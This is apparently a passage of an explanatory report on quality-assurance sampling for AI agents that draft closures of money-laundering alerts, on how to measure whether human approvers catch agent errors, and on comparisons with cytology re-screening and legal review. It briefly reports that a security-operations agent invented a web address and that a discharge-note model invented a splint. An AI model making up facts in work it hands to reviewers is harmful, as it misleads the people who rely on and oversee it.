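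When FinCEN announced the UBS fine, it warned firms against simply "papering" their dispositions of apparent risks, meaning writing them up without really assessing the risks. FinCEN was discussing checks on customers, not alert closures, but a bank with a good agent can also produce excellent write-ups for every alert while its approvers assess nothing.

### Items that grade the approver

A bank could add items that depend on what the approver did:

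1. Did the approver leave a false statement in the draft?
2. Did the approver leave a visible gap open, for example where the agent reported that it could not retrieve the login data?
3. Did the approver miss a relevant record that the agent had ignored, such as an earlier alert on a related account?
4. Did the approver write a note of their own, naming a record they opened and what it showed?

As an example of the first item, suppose the draft says deposits rose 40% last April, but the statements show 14%. Closing the alert is still right, and a lenient re-reviewer might still give full marks on the six original items. But an approver who had opened the statements could have noticed the mistake.

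Harmless mistakes of this kind are probably more common than wrong closures, so they give the re-reviewer more evidence. In Torres and colleagues' tests on synthetic alerts, citation validity was 0.98. If each draft has ten citations and 2% of citations are faulty at random, about 18% of drafts contain at least one faulty citation. If the faults cluster in a few drafts, the share will be lower.

One uncorrected mistake is weak evidence against an approver. A sensible approver may check only the two facts that decide the case and skip the other eight citations, so a false statement about a central fact should count for more than a wrong date in a side remark. Checking every statement against the records also takes the re-reviewer much longer than reading the draft. The item works only when the agent makes mistakes, so a better agent gives the re-reviewer fewer chances to notice an inattentive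 approver.

The second item is the easiest to score because the re-reviewer can see the gap without special skill. The third requires the re-reviewer to search beyond the draft. The fourth is easy to fake because an approver under time pressure can reword a line of the draft or paste the same note every time.

Berkovic suggests an override rate that stays near zero may also indicate rubber-stamping. The rate describes an approver's whole record, not one file, so it does not belong on the scorecard. It also means little unless the bank has some idea how often the agent is wrong.

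The bank should total the approver's items separately. If it instead adds a ten-point item on false statements to the existing 100 points, an unread draft with a false statement scores 100 out of 110, or 91%, and passes comfortably.

### What thinner files would do

US rules may lead banks to keep less in the file. In the October 2025 answers described in the first section, FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed that banks need not document a decision not to file a SAR. FinCEN had encouraged such records since at least 2006. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, it did so to support internal review and audit, which is what QA uses the records for.

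In its answers, FinCEN says a bank need not document more than its own policies and controls require, but may want fuller records for complex investigations. Political pressure, however, is towards less documentation. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* recounts that a Treasury under secretary acknowledged banks' complaints about an "increasingly onerous" level of documentation. FinCEN's proposed programme rule of April 2026 quotes the Treasury secretary's criticism of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*.

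When a file records little of the evidence behind a closure, the re-reviewer has to gather it again. If that lengthens a re-review from 20 minutes to 40, the team in the previous section, with 167 reviewer hours a month, can check about 250 closures instead of 500. The re-reviewer also can't tell whether the analyst gathered too little evidence or failed to document it, and may unfairly fault the analyst for missing information that reached the bank after the closure. One advantage is that a re-reviewer with little to read has to reach an independent conclusion.

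Agent drafts are unlikely to lose detail, because the text costs almost nothing to produce. The approver's comments are more likely to, since they take staff time and the law does not require them. A bank that wants evidence about its approvers should require the comments in its own policy. If it wants shorter files, it should cut the agent's text first.

### When two re-reviewers disagree

Anyone who relies on these scores assumes that another re-reviewer would have given much the same marks. Berkovic says that almost nobody measures whether re-reviewers agree, and points out that if two of them score a case differently, the error rate partly depends on who did the re-review. He gives no figures for how often they disagree.

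A bank can measure it by giving two people the same files, but the simplest figure is misleading. Suppose two re-reviewers each score the same 100 closures and each fails five, but only two of the failed files are the same. They agree on 94 files out of 100 (92 passes and 2 fails). Yet two people who each failed five files at random would agree on about 90.5 on average. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

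(94 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5) = 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between re-reviewers, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two re-reviewers each found errors in 5% of files, but mostly in different files, the bank would see the same error rate from both.

Banks can reduce disagreement among re-reviewers with calibration sessions. As Berkovic describes them, all the re-reviewers score the same files, the bank measures how far their scores diverge, and it rewrites the scoring rules where they differ. It makes sense for them to score alone before discussing the files, because otherwise they may all adopt the most senior person's view. For example, one re-reviewer might take "related accounts" to mean accounts in the customer's own name, while another includes an account belonging to the owner's husband. The bank then defines the term in the scorecard, and the group scores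 new files to see whether their scores diverge less. Berkovic says the disagreement usually comes from ambiguous rules, not analysts' errors.

Re-reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong, because they may all accept the same mistake after reading the same persuasive agent draft. The items about the approver also need separate calibration. Two people checking a percentage against a bank statement should nearly always agree, but they may well disagree about whether the approver should have followed up on missing login data.

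## How many re-reviews it takes to find a wrong closure

Even a re-reviewer who scores every file correctly finds only the wrong closures in the sample. Wrong closures are probably rare, so a sample can easily contain none.

### The chance of finding nothing

Let w be the share of all closures that are wrong. If the QA lead draws one closure at random, the chance that it is right is 1 − w. The chance that two random closures are both right is (1 − w) × (1 − w), so for a sample of n closures:

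chance that the sample contains no wrong closure = (1 − w)^n

The illustrative team described earlier closes 10,000 alerts a month and re-reviews a random 500. If w is 0.2%, 20 of the 10,000 closures are wrong. (This rate and the others in the worked examples are assumptions. Berkovic points out that no US regulator publishes a benchmark error rate.) The chance that QA finds none of those 20 in a given month is 0.998^500, or about 37%.

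The sample is much less likely to include a wrong closure from any one investigator. QA re-reviews about 42 of each investigator's closures a month, so if 0.2% of an investigator's closures are wrong, the sample will include none of them in about 92% of months (0.998^42 ≈ 0.92).

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong closure, the bank must re-review enough alerts to bring the chance of finding none, (1 − w)^n, down to 0.05. With w = 0.002, n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.998, or about 1,500 re-reviews. That is three times the team's sample, and at 20 minutes each it would take three full-time reviewers instead of one.

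| Assumed wrong-closure rate | 42 re-reviews find nothing | 500 re-reviews find nothing | Re-reviews for a 95% chance of a find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 92% of months | 37% of months | about 1,500 |
| 1% | 66% | 0.7% | about 300 |
| 2% | 43% | under 0.1% | about 150 |

So if the whole team is closing 1% or 2% of its alerts wrongly, 500 re-reviews will almost certainly find at least one wrong closure. They are much less useful for judging individuals. If an investigator approves every draft unread and the agent writing the drafts is wrong 2% of the time, as in the bottom row, the re-reviews would still find none of that investigator's wrong closures in 43% of months.

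### What a clean sample rules out

A QA team that has found no wrong closures can use the same formula to estimate how high the error rate could still be, by setting (1 − w)^n to 0.05 and solving for w. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − w) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When w is small, ln(1 − w) is very close to −w, so w is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three: if a random sample of n items contains no errors, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Berkovic gives the example of a clean sample of 30, which establishes only that the rate is probably below 10%. (The exact figure is 9.5%.)

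The 95% means that if the true rate of wrong closures were above 3/n, fewer than one in 20 samples of n closures would turn up none. The probability that the true rate is below 3/n need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the bank already knew about its closures.

For the illustrative team, a clean sample of 500 gives an upper bound of 0.6%, or 60 wrong closures a month, which is three times the number we assumed. A clean month for one investigator gives an upper bound of about 7%, or nearly 60 of that person's 833 closures, so it isn't evidence of careful work.

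Finding one wrong closure in a sample of 500 also leaves the error rate uncertain. The sample rate is 0.2%, which matches the true rate in this example, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%. At the upper end, the month would have about 110 wrong closures.

Month-to-month changes are also mostly noise. Suppose the true rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, perhaps because a vendor has updated the agent. The sample of 500 should then contain two wrong closures on average instead of one, but it will contain one or none in about 41% of months. If the rate stays at 0.2%, the sample will still contain two or more in about 26% of months. A manager who reacted to each month's figure would often retrain people for no reason and often miss a real deterioration.

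### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The formula uses the sample size but not the total number of closures, because each random draw has the same chance of picking a wrong closure however many alerts were closed. For the same reason, the OCC's sample sizes do not increase with population size when the population is large.

Berkovic contrasts reviewing 5% of 200 alerts with reviewing 5% of 500,000. The first sample has 10 files, and if all of them were closed correctly, the bank can rule out only error rates above about 26%. The second has 25,000 files, and a clean result would rule out rates above about 0.012%. He calls the second sample wasteful, which is fair if the bank wants a single error rate for all 500,000 alerts. But if 600 investigators closed those alerts, the sample averages only about 42 files per investigator.

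Population size does matter when the sample is a large share of the population. A form in the Nippon Foundation's library for rechecking laboratory slides corrects for this by multiplying the calculated sample by the population and dividing by the sum of the two. A calculated sample of 500 falls to 476 for a population of 10,000 and to 312 for one investigator's 833 closures, though 312 is still far more than 42.

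### Pooling months and comparing investigators

A bank that can't do 1,500 re-reviews a month can combine several months of results. The team reaches 1,500 in a quarter, which gives it a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong closure if the error rate is 0.2%. Reaching the same number for one investigator takes three years. After one year, with about 504 re-reviews, there is still a 36% chance of finding no wrong closures by an investigator with that error rate.

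Pooling assumes that the rate of wrong closures stays the same over the period. A year's pooled figure could cover three versions of the agent and an investigator who became less careful in June. Pooling therefore works better for a quarterly estimate of the whole team than for judging one investigator.

A month's re-reviews are too few to compare investigators. Suppose all 12 are equally careful and QA finds one wrong closure among 500 re-reviews, or about 42 per investigator. The investigator who signed it has a measured error rate of 2.4%, and the other 11 have 0%. The difference is luck, but under the common practice of sampling people more heavily after a mistake, QA would concentrate on an investigator who is as careful as the rest.

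### When wrong closures cluster

So far we have assumed that wrong closures are scattered at random. When an agent closes the alerts, they may well not be, because a program that misreads one kind of record is likely to misread it every time.

Suppose all 20 wrong closures come from 400 alerts on foreign wires, so 5% of those closures are wrong and the other 9,600 are correct. A simple random sample of 500 still finds no wrong closures in about 37% of months, because its chance of finding one depends only on the overall error rate. But finding one is now more useful, because the bank then knows where to look for the other 19.

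Risk-weighted sampling greatly improves the chance of finding a wrong closure when QA samples the right group, and a wrong guess reduces it only slightly. If QA takes 100 of its 500 re-reviews from the 400 foreign-wire alerts, it will miss every wrong closure there in fewer than 1% of months. If it takes the 100 from a different group of 400 alerts and spreads its other re-reviews over everything else, the chance of finding no wrong closures rises from 37% to about 43%. The increase is this small only because QA keeps most of its sample for alerts it has no reason to suspect.

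Sampling whole batches is riskier than sampling individual closures. Suppose QA re-reviews all 500 closures from one randomly chosen day out of the month's 20 working days. If a faulty data feed caused all 20 of the month's errors on a single day, QA would have a 1 in 20 chance of finding them all, and would otherwise find none.

### The 10% rule for cervical smears

There appear to be no published data on how well banks' samples perform, but medical laboratories have run a similar system for decades for cervical smears (Pap tests), which are slides of cells from the neck of the womb. A technician looks for abnormal cells that may develop into cancer and passes suspicious slides to a pathologist. Most slides are negative, and a missed abnormality may not come to light for years.

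US federal regulations (eCFR) require a laboratory to re-screen at least 10% of the cases its technicians read as negative. The laboratory must choose these cases at random from its whole caseload and include patients with above-average risk. It must finish re-screening before it reports the results, so a bank would call this quality control rather than QA. It must also compare each reader's results with its overall figures. New York State's standard (Wadsworth Center, 2021) applies the 10% to each technician separately.

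*Revisão rápida de esfregaços cervicais como método de garantia interna de qualidade* (Amaral, Santos and colleagues, 2003) reports a Brazilian laboratory's test of what a 10% review catches. Senior technicians fully re-screened about 10% of 2,750 cervical smears that technicians had read as negative. Two pathologists then read every slide separately, with a third for disagreements, and found 84 abnormal, most of them borderline.

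The 10% review found six of the 84 abnormal slides. The sample contained 12 of them, and the re-screeners recognised half. The other 72 were not in the sample. The review found one of the six most serious abnormalities.

The review would have given the laboratory a fair idea of how often its technicians missed something, because six in 261 is 2.3%, not far below the true rate of 3.1%. But it protected patients very poorly, since 78 of the 84 would have received a wrong result. Similarly, a 5% sample of closed alerts can give the bank a rough error rate, but it leaves about 95% of the wrong closures in place unless finding one prompts a wider search.

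Laboratories have also tried choosing which slides to re-screen by risk. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* describes a 1998 trial that re-screened every negative slide from clinics where more than 20% of smears were abnormal, and 5% of those from other clinics. It found missed abnormalities in 5.9% of the slides, compared with 3% in a random 10% sample. But an earlier study that Amaral and colleagues cite found no significant difference between random re-screening and re-screening on clinical grounds. Its explanation was that high-risk patients have more lesions, but technicians do not make more mistakes on their slides.

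Knowing how a case turned out is a much stronger guide to which decisions to re-review. In one study in a table from the CDC, the US public health agency, re-screeners revised about 71% of 351 negative smear readings from women who were diagnosed with a serious lesion within the next five years. Another laboratory, which combined a random sample with high-risk patients, revised 0.28% of 3,962. Re-screeners who know that disease followed may be quicker to see it on the slide, which would inflate the first figure. When a patient has a serious abnormality, the federal rule requires the laboratory to review her negative slides from the previous five years. A bank could do the same with the closed alerts of any customer on whom it later files a SAR.

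### When the re-reviewer also misses errors

The re-screeners in the Brazilian study missed half of the abnormal slides they checked. *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) found a higher miss rate in a clinical trial with 25,124 slides, where routine manual re-screening missed 73% of abnormalities, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening. One likely reason is that re-screeners see only slides that another trained person has already judged normal, so the easy abnormalities are gone.

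If a re-reviewer recognises a share s of the wrong closures in the sample, the chance of finding nothing becomes (1 − sw)^n.

| Share the re-reviewer recognises | 500 re-reviews find nothing | Re-reviews for a 95% chance of a find |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% of months | about 1,500 |
| 50% | 61% | about 3,000 |
| 27%, as in the 2001 trial | 76% | about 5,500 |

The rule of three also weakens when re-reviewers miss wrong closures. A sample of 500 with no wrong closures found gives an upper bound of 0.6% only if re-reviewers recognise every wrong closure. If they recognise half, the bound is 1.2%, or 120 wrong closures a month.

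There is no published figure for how many wrong closures bank re-reviewers recognise, and the 27% may not apply to them. A missed cell on a slide is a failure to see something, whereas a bank re-reviewer can run a new search and find an account that the first analyst never looked for. But the re-reviewer also has the agent's written case for closing the alert, which gives them a reason to agree, and a bare slide comes with no such argument.

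Laboratories that ignored this problem overestimated how many abnormal smears they caught. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most US laboratories, relying on re-screening, claimed to catch well above 95%. Large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%. Re-screening negative slides cannot show what the re-screener also misses, because the sample includes no slides already known to be abnormal.

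Their laboratory in Montreal used rapid pre-screening instead. One technician looked at each slide for 45 to 90 seconds before a second technician, who didn't know the first result, screened it fully. Since the quick look covered abnormal slides as well as normal ones, the laboratory could measure what share of known abnormalities it caught and adjust the miss rate of full screening for those it didn't. If the quick look catches 70% of abnormalities and full screening appears to miss 10%, for example, the corrected miss rate is 10% ÷ 0.7, or about 14%. The correction assumes that the two technicians miss different slides. If both miss the same difficult ones, the true rate is higher.

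A bank could copy this by having a second person assess some alerts before the first decision, including alerts that the team later escalates.

### Finding a poor reader

Pre-screening showed that the Montreal laboratory as a whole caught 85% to 88% of abnormal smears, but individual technicians caught anywhere from 64% to 100%. None of these studies directly measured how often a random 10% review identifies the weakest technician, but their figures allow an estimate.

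If 3.5% of slides are abnormal, a technician who catches 64% of them misses an abnormality in about 1.3% of the slides she calls negative, and one who catches 88% misses one in about 0.4%. If each calls 3,000 slides negative, the laboratory re-screens 300 from each. Re-screeners who recognise 30% of the missed abnormalities they see will find no misses by the first technician about 31% of the time, and none by the second about 68% of the time. So finding no misses is only weak evidence of good work, and a single find doesn't show that a technician is poor.

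Renshaw and colleagues also tested a simpler way to identify weak readers, using the share of slides that each technician called abnormal. In the first eight months, when the laboratory was catching 85% of abnormalities, this share correlated strongly with accuracy (0.83). In the second period, when the laboratory was catching 88%, the correlation was only 0.28, and it vanished in a subset of technicians who together caught 95%. These correlations are rough because each comparison included only 11 to 15 technicians. A bank's nearest equivalent is each investigator's escalation rate, which might likewise be useful only when a team is doing badly.

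### A quick look at everything

Laboratories that were unhappy with 10% sampling could instead take a quick look at every negative slide, known as rapid review. In the Brazilian study, technicians spent one minute on each of the 2,750 slides and found 62 of the 84 abnormal ones, including all six of the most serious, with 36 false alarms. Arbyn and Schenck pooled fourteen studies in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* and also favoured rapid review. Fully re-screening a slide catches more than a quick look, but on their figures, rapid review of every slide would find 4.7 times as many missed abnormal slides as fully re-screening a random 10%.

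Rapid pre-screening also made better use of staff time than random review. *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008) followed 6,135 smears over a year. Rapid pre-screening found 132 missed abnormalities, against 7 for the random 10% and 32 for re-screening by clinical risk. It took twice as long as the random review but found more than nine times as many missed abnormalities per hour.

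Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008), in *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*, came to the same conclusion, though their numbers support it less strongly than they suggest. The quick look found 77 abnormal slides among 3,067, while full re-screening of 370 slides found 22. If those 370 were typical, the 3,067 slides would have included about 180 abnormal ones, and the quick look would have missed more than half of them. Utagawa and colleagues still thought the 10% review was useful for checking inexperienced staff.

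By 1999 every laboratory in Wales was giving negative slides a rapid second look, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme. At least two mixed in slides they knew were abnormal, to test whether the quick look worked.

For the illustrative team, spending one minute on each of 10,000 closures would take 167 hours, the same as 500 full re-reviews. The real time would be longer. Utagawa and colleagues found that a nominal one-minute look took between 1.5 and 4.25 minutes, including the paperwork and changing slides. If the quick look caught even a quarter of the 20 wrong closures, it would find five a month, while the sample would find one on average.

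A bank probably would not achieve this. Everything a technician needs is on the slide, but the evidence that an alert was wrongly closed may be in an account that the draft never mentions. In one minute a re-reviewer can read little more than the agent's summary, so the re-review would amount to a second rubber stamp. A quick look could catch visible faults, such as another customer's records or a failed data request, but finding the rest would still take full re-reviews.

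### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers use a method closer to sampling closed alerts. In a large lawsuit, software may sort millions of documents by likely relevance, and the lawyers read only the most promising. To estimate what they missed, they review a random sample of the rest. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unread documents that are relevant, which corresponds to w, the share of closed alerts that needed escalation.

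A sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. One paper describes an "odd fixation" on this number, which some reviewers built into their rule for when to stop reading. Banks have a similar habit of using 5%, which Berkovic calls convention rather than regulation.

A margin of error of 2 points is of little use when the rate itself is below 1%. Elusion also doesn't measure recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found, which is what lawyers most want to know. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that samples of 385, or even 2,400, give only a coarse estimate of recall, with a margin of error several times larger than practitioners suppose. Such a sample "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success".

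Suppose the lawyers found 4,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. They sample 2,399 of the unread ones and find that 24, or 1%, are relevant. That suggests they missed about 1,000 documents, so their recall, the share of all relevant documents they found, is about 80%. But the 95% interval for the 1% figure runs from about 0.64% to 1.5%, so recall could be anywhere from 73% to 86%. If they had sampled only 385 and found four relevant, the range would be about 60% to 93%.

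The same reasoning applies to the bank's 20 wrong closures. If the team also escalated 480 alerts correctly, it missed 20 of the 500 that needed escalation, or 4%. If it escalated only 80 correctly, it missed 20 of 100, or 20%. The wrong-closure rate is 0.2% in both cases. QA could find no errors in a month's sample of 500 closed alerts even if 60 closures were wrong. With only 80 correct escalations, the bank would then have missed 60 of 140 suspicious alerts, or 43%.

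## Why the sample cannot separate the agent's accuracy from the approver's care

If a bank correctly re-investigated every closure from a given month, it would know its wrong-closure rate exactly. It still would not know whether its approvers had read anything, because a low rate can come from an accurate agent, from approvers who correct a poor one, or from a mixture of the two.

### One measurement and two unknowns

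Call the agent error rate q and the catch rate c. If the agent proposes to close N alerts, qN of those drafts are wrong. Approvers catch a share c of the wrong drafts and escalate the alerts instead, which leaves q(1 − c)N wrong closures. The escalated alerts are no longer closures, so the bank has N − qcN closures in all. Dividing the wrong closures by all closures gives the wrong-closure rate w, and N cancels out:

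w = q(1 − c) ÷ (1 − qc)

When the agent makes few mistakes, the bottom of the fraction is almost 1, so w is very nearly q(1 − c).

The formula assumes that approvers never escalate an alert the agent was right to close. They sometimes will, but this hardly affects w. With an agent error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 80%, w is 0.202%. If approvers also escalate 1% of the alerts the agent was right to close, w rises to 0.204%.

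QA estimates only w, and many pairs of q and c produce the same w. Rearranging the formula gives c = (q − w) ÷ (q(1 − w)). For a wrong-closure rate of 0.2%, the possible pairs include these:

| Agent error rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 |
| 0.4% | 50% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 2% | 90% |
| 5% | 96% |

A bank that finds errors in 0.2% of its sampled closures can conclude that its agent is wrong at least 0.2% of the time, because an approver's checks can remove wrong closures the agent proposed but cannot add any. The bank cannot tell from this figure what share of the agent's wrong closures the approver catches.

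### Two teams with the same QA result

Two hypothetical teams each receive 10,000 drafts a month that propose closing an alert. The careful team has a mediocre agent and approvers who check its work, while the careless team has an excellent agent and approvers who read nothing.

| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 0 |
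| Wrong drafts caught | 80 | 0 |
| Wrong drafts signed off | 20 | 20 |
| Total closures | 9,920 | 10,000 |
| Wrong-closure rate | 0.202% | 0.200% |

A 5% sample from either team contains one wrong closure on average. Re-reviewing every closure would find 20 wrong ones in each team, so a bigger sample would not distinguish the teams.

The difference matters when the bank acts on the result. Suppose it is satisfied with 0.2% and lets the agent close alerts without approval, the later stage that Sardine recommends for lower-risk alerts. The careless team still has 20 wrong closures a month. The careful team now has 100, and the bank could not have foreseen the increase from that team's QA results.

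Or suppose a software update makes the agent misread foreign wires, adding 400 wrong drafts in a month. If the careful team's approvers keep catching 80%, they sign off 80 more wrong closures than usual and make about 320 extra overrides over the month. The bank can tell from the rise in overrides within days that something has changed. The careless team signs off all 400, and the bank probably discovers this only when QA re-reviews that month's closures.

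The two teams could also be the same team at different times. A vendor improves an agent until its error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the approvers, who now find almost nothing wrong, gradually stop looking. Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, argues in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that people cannot stay focused on checking work that is nearly always right, so the risk is greater with more accurate systems. If he is correct, the catch rate falls as the agent improves. The bank's measured error rate could stay at 0.2% throughout, even as the approvers stopped catching errors.

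### Estimating the catch rate from overrides

Overrides are the obvious difference between the two teams. The careful team made 80 correct ones, and the careless team made none. If the bank knows how many overrides were correct, it has a second measurement, and can estimate the catch rate:

c = correct overrides ÷ (correct overrides + wrong closures)

For the careful team this is 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80%. The bank has to judge each override by the same test it applies to closures, so an override can be correct even if the investigation ends without a SAR.

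The number of wrong closures is harder to get because it has to be estimated from the QA sample. A 5% sample of the careful team's closures is 496 files. If the re-reviewer finds one wrong closure, the bank multiplies by 20 and estimates 20 wrong closures in all, which gives a catch rate of 80%. But one wrong closure in 496 is compatible with anything from about one to about 111 in the whole month, so the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 42% to 99%.

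Pooling several months narrows the interval, though slowly. If every month resembles the first, the results are as follows:

| Period | Correct overrides | Wrong closures in the sample | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 80 | 1 | 80% | 42% to 99% |
| One quarter | 240 | 3 | 80% | 58% to 95% |
| One year | 960 | 12 | 80% | 70% to 89% |

After a year the bank would have a useful figure for the team, as long as neither the agent nor the approvers had changed.

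The estimated catch rate also tends to be too high, because re-reviewers miss some wrong closures. If they recognise only half of them, the team signed off 40 wrong drafts and its catch rate is 67%. The calculation omits errors that neither approvers nor re-reviewers can recognise.

The method fails almost completely for a single approver. With 12 investigators, each makes about seven correct overrides a month, and QA usually finds no wrong closures in the 42 or so files it samples from each. The estimated catch rate is then 100%, but a clean sample of that size is also compatible with nearly 60 wrong closures, in which case the approver caught only about 11% of the wrong drafts.

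For the careless team, a single wrong closure in the sample makes the estimate zero. In the 37% of months when the sample contains no wrong closures, the calculation is zero divided by zero, so the bank has no estimate.

### Why a near-zero override rate is ambiguous

Counting overrides is much easier than estimating misses, so a bank may be tempted to watch only the override rate. Berkovic treats a near-zero rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping and a persistently high rate as a sign that the agent is badly calibrated.

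If approvers override only wrong drafts, the override rate is q × c, where q is the agent's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the approver catches. The rate is therefore low when the agent is accurate, but also when the approver is careless. Suppose a team makes no overrides in 10,000 drafts. By the rule of three, q × c is probably below 0.03%. This result fits an agent that is wrong once in 10,000 drafts and an approver who catches every error, but it also fits an agent that is wrong 2% of the time and an approver who catches 1% of its errors.

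QA sampling can sometimes show whether overrides are rare because the agent is accurate or because the approver misses its errors. If several months of samples put the wrong-closure rate at about 0.2%, the agent must be wrong at least that often, and with almost no overrides the approver can't be catching much more than 13% of its errors. If the samples contain no wrong closures, they can't separate the two explanations.

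A field study of security analysts produced this kind of result. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that drafts reports on alerts in a university's security operations centre, which monitors the university's network for intrusions. The job closely resembles clearing money-laundering alerts, since most alerts are harmless and an analyst has to gather evidence from several systems to confirm this. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts. They then compared the agent's drafts with the reports that six other analysts filed on 108 alerts.

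The agent judged 38 of these alerts benign, and the study's counts imply that the analysts agreed every time. Nobody independently checked whether the agent was right, so the agreement could mean that the agent was accurate or that the analysts accepted whatever it wrote.

Other records suggest that these analysts were paying attention at least some of the time, in ways an override rate would not show. They attached their own screenshots to 51 alerts, and on 12 they supplied evidence the agent's tools had failed to retrieve. One analyst asked the agent where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the agent had invented it.

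### Overrides that correct nothing

The analysts changed many of the agent's other verdicts, but few of these changes clearly corrected a mistake. Seven times the agent called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues found one clear agent error among the seven and considered the other six to be judgement calls. A manager who counted all seven as errors caught would greatly overstate how many mistakes the analysts had corrected.

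The changes also ran mostly in one direction. Of 40 alerts that the agent labeled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign. On 34 alerts they deleted the action it recommended, and they never added one. Local knowledge explains part of this, since 15 of the 26 came from one rule that flagged a kind of network tunnel the analysts knew students often set up on their own devices. But the analysts were also choosing the option that created less work. A bank needs approvers to override in the opposite direction, by escalating an alert that the agent recommended closing.

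Approvers are probably less likely to correct an agent's mistake when doing so takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions attributed to an AI system when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A bank's software creates a similar obstacle if it lets an approver accept a draft with one click but requires a page of reasons to escalate it.

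Some overrides are wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, counts following incorrect advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. A raw override rate combines errors that people caught with good advice that they rejected. Suppose the careful team's approvers catch 80 wrong drafts but also wrongly escalate 1% of the 9,900 right ones, which adds 99 overrides. If the bank treats all 179 overrides as correct, it calculates a catch rate of 90%, and its investigators have 99 unnecessary cases to investigate.

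A target for overrides would make things worse. If the bank set a target of 0.8%, the careful team's rate, the careless approvers could meet it by escalating 80 drafts at random, of which an average of 0.16 would be wrong. Their override rate and wrong-closure rate would then match the careful team's. Only the outcomes of the 80 escalations would differ, so the bank has to record whether each override proved right. Approvers could game that measure too, because those who escalate the drafts in which the agent expresses least confidence will be right more often than chance without opening any of the evidence. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the general point that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the figures.

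Counting edits to the draft's wording instead of overrides is no better. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the software vendor measured how much physicians had changed 960 AI-written notes. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes untouched, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. That wide range probably reflects how people like to write as much as how carefully they read.

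### Bankers expect the problem, but nobody has measured it

Bankers themselves consider deference to AI a serious risk. For Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), the company, which sells compliance software and services, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026. One question asked which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework:

| Answer | Share |
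|---|---|
| Automation bias | 34.21% |
| Misaligned incentives | 27.19% |
| Skills gap | 21.49% |
| Shadow AI (tools that staff use without authorisation) | 17.11% |

The report defines automation bias as reviewers' tendency to defer to an algorithm's output instead of using their own judgement. About 60% of respondents were directors or above, so many of them were describing people they manage. The survey measured their concerns and did not measure how often approvers miss errors. Respondents also had to choose one of four answers, and the top two overlap. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer, who had expected skills or incentives to come first, told American Banker that people whose employers reward speed will probably defer to the AI.

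Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the catch rate for closures of money-laundering alerts. Gabani found evidence about human reviewers or users in only three of 18 sources on fraud and investigation, and none of the three measured how often bank staff correct an agent's closures. He asks for future studies to report reviewers' accuracy and over-reliance.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), the closest study on money laundering, describes a system that finds accounts used to move criminals' money and writes an explanation of each alert for three full-time analysts. During a month of live use, the yield, meaning the share of alerts that were genuinely suspicious, was over 89%, compared with 61% for the older rules. The yield measures how well the system chooses which alerts to raise, not how carefully the analysts review them. If the analysts' own judgements determined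 which alerts counted as genuine, persuasive explanations may have inflated the figure.

### Catch rates in other fields

Medicine has better data, because researchers can give doctors AI output with known errors and see what they do with it.

The closest match to approving a written draft is *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a 2025 study in which six emergency physicians finalised notes drafted by a language model. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented statement, about a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The catch rate was therefore 83%, but with one false statement and six people, the 95% interval runs from 36% to almost 100%. The error was also easy to recognise, because the record of the visit would show whether anyone had applied a splint.

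The audit also found six omissions. When physicians wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases. The study infers that the missing items were mostly unimportant, but people may also rarely notice what is absent. That would be a problem for a bank, because a wrong closure often depends on something the agent never looked up.

There is more data on images than on written drafts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, with and without AI. On some scans the AI marked aneurysms, dangerous bulges in an artery, that were not there. Inexperienced readers judged scans unremarkable in 63.3% of readings when they worked alone, but in only 23.3% when they saw the AI's false marks. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed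 at 63.3% for very experienced readers. If each group's unaided rate is taken as the most it could manage, the three groups caught roughly 37%, 78% and 100% of the AI's false marks.

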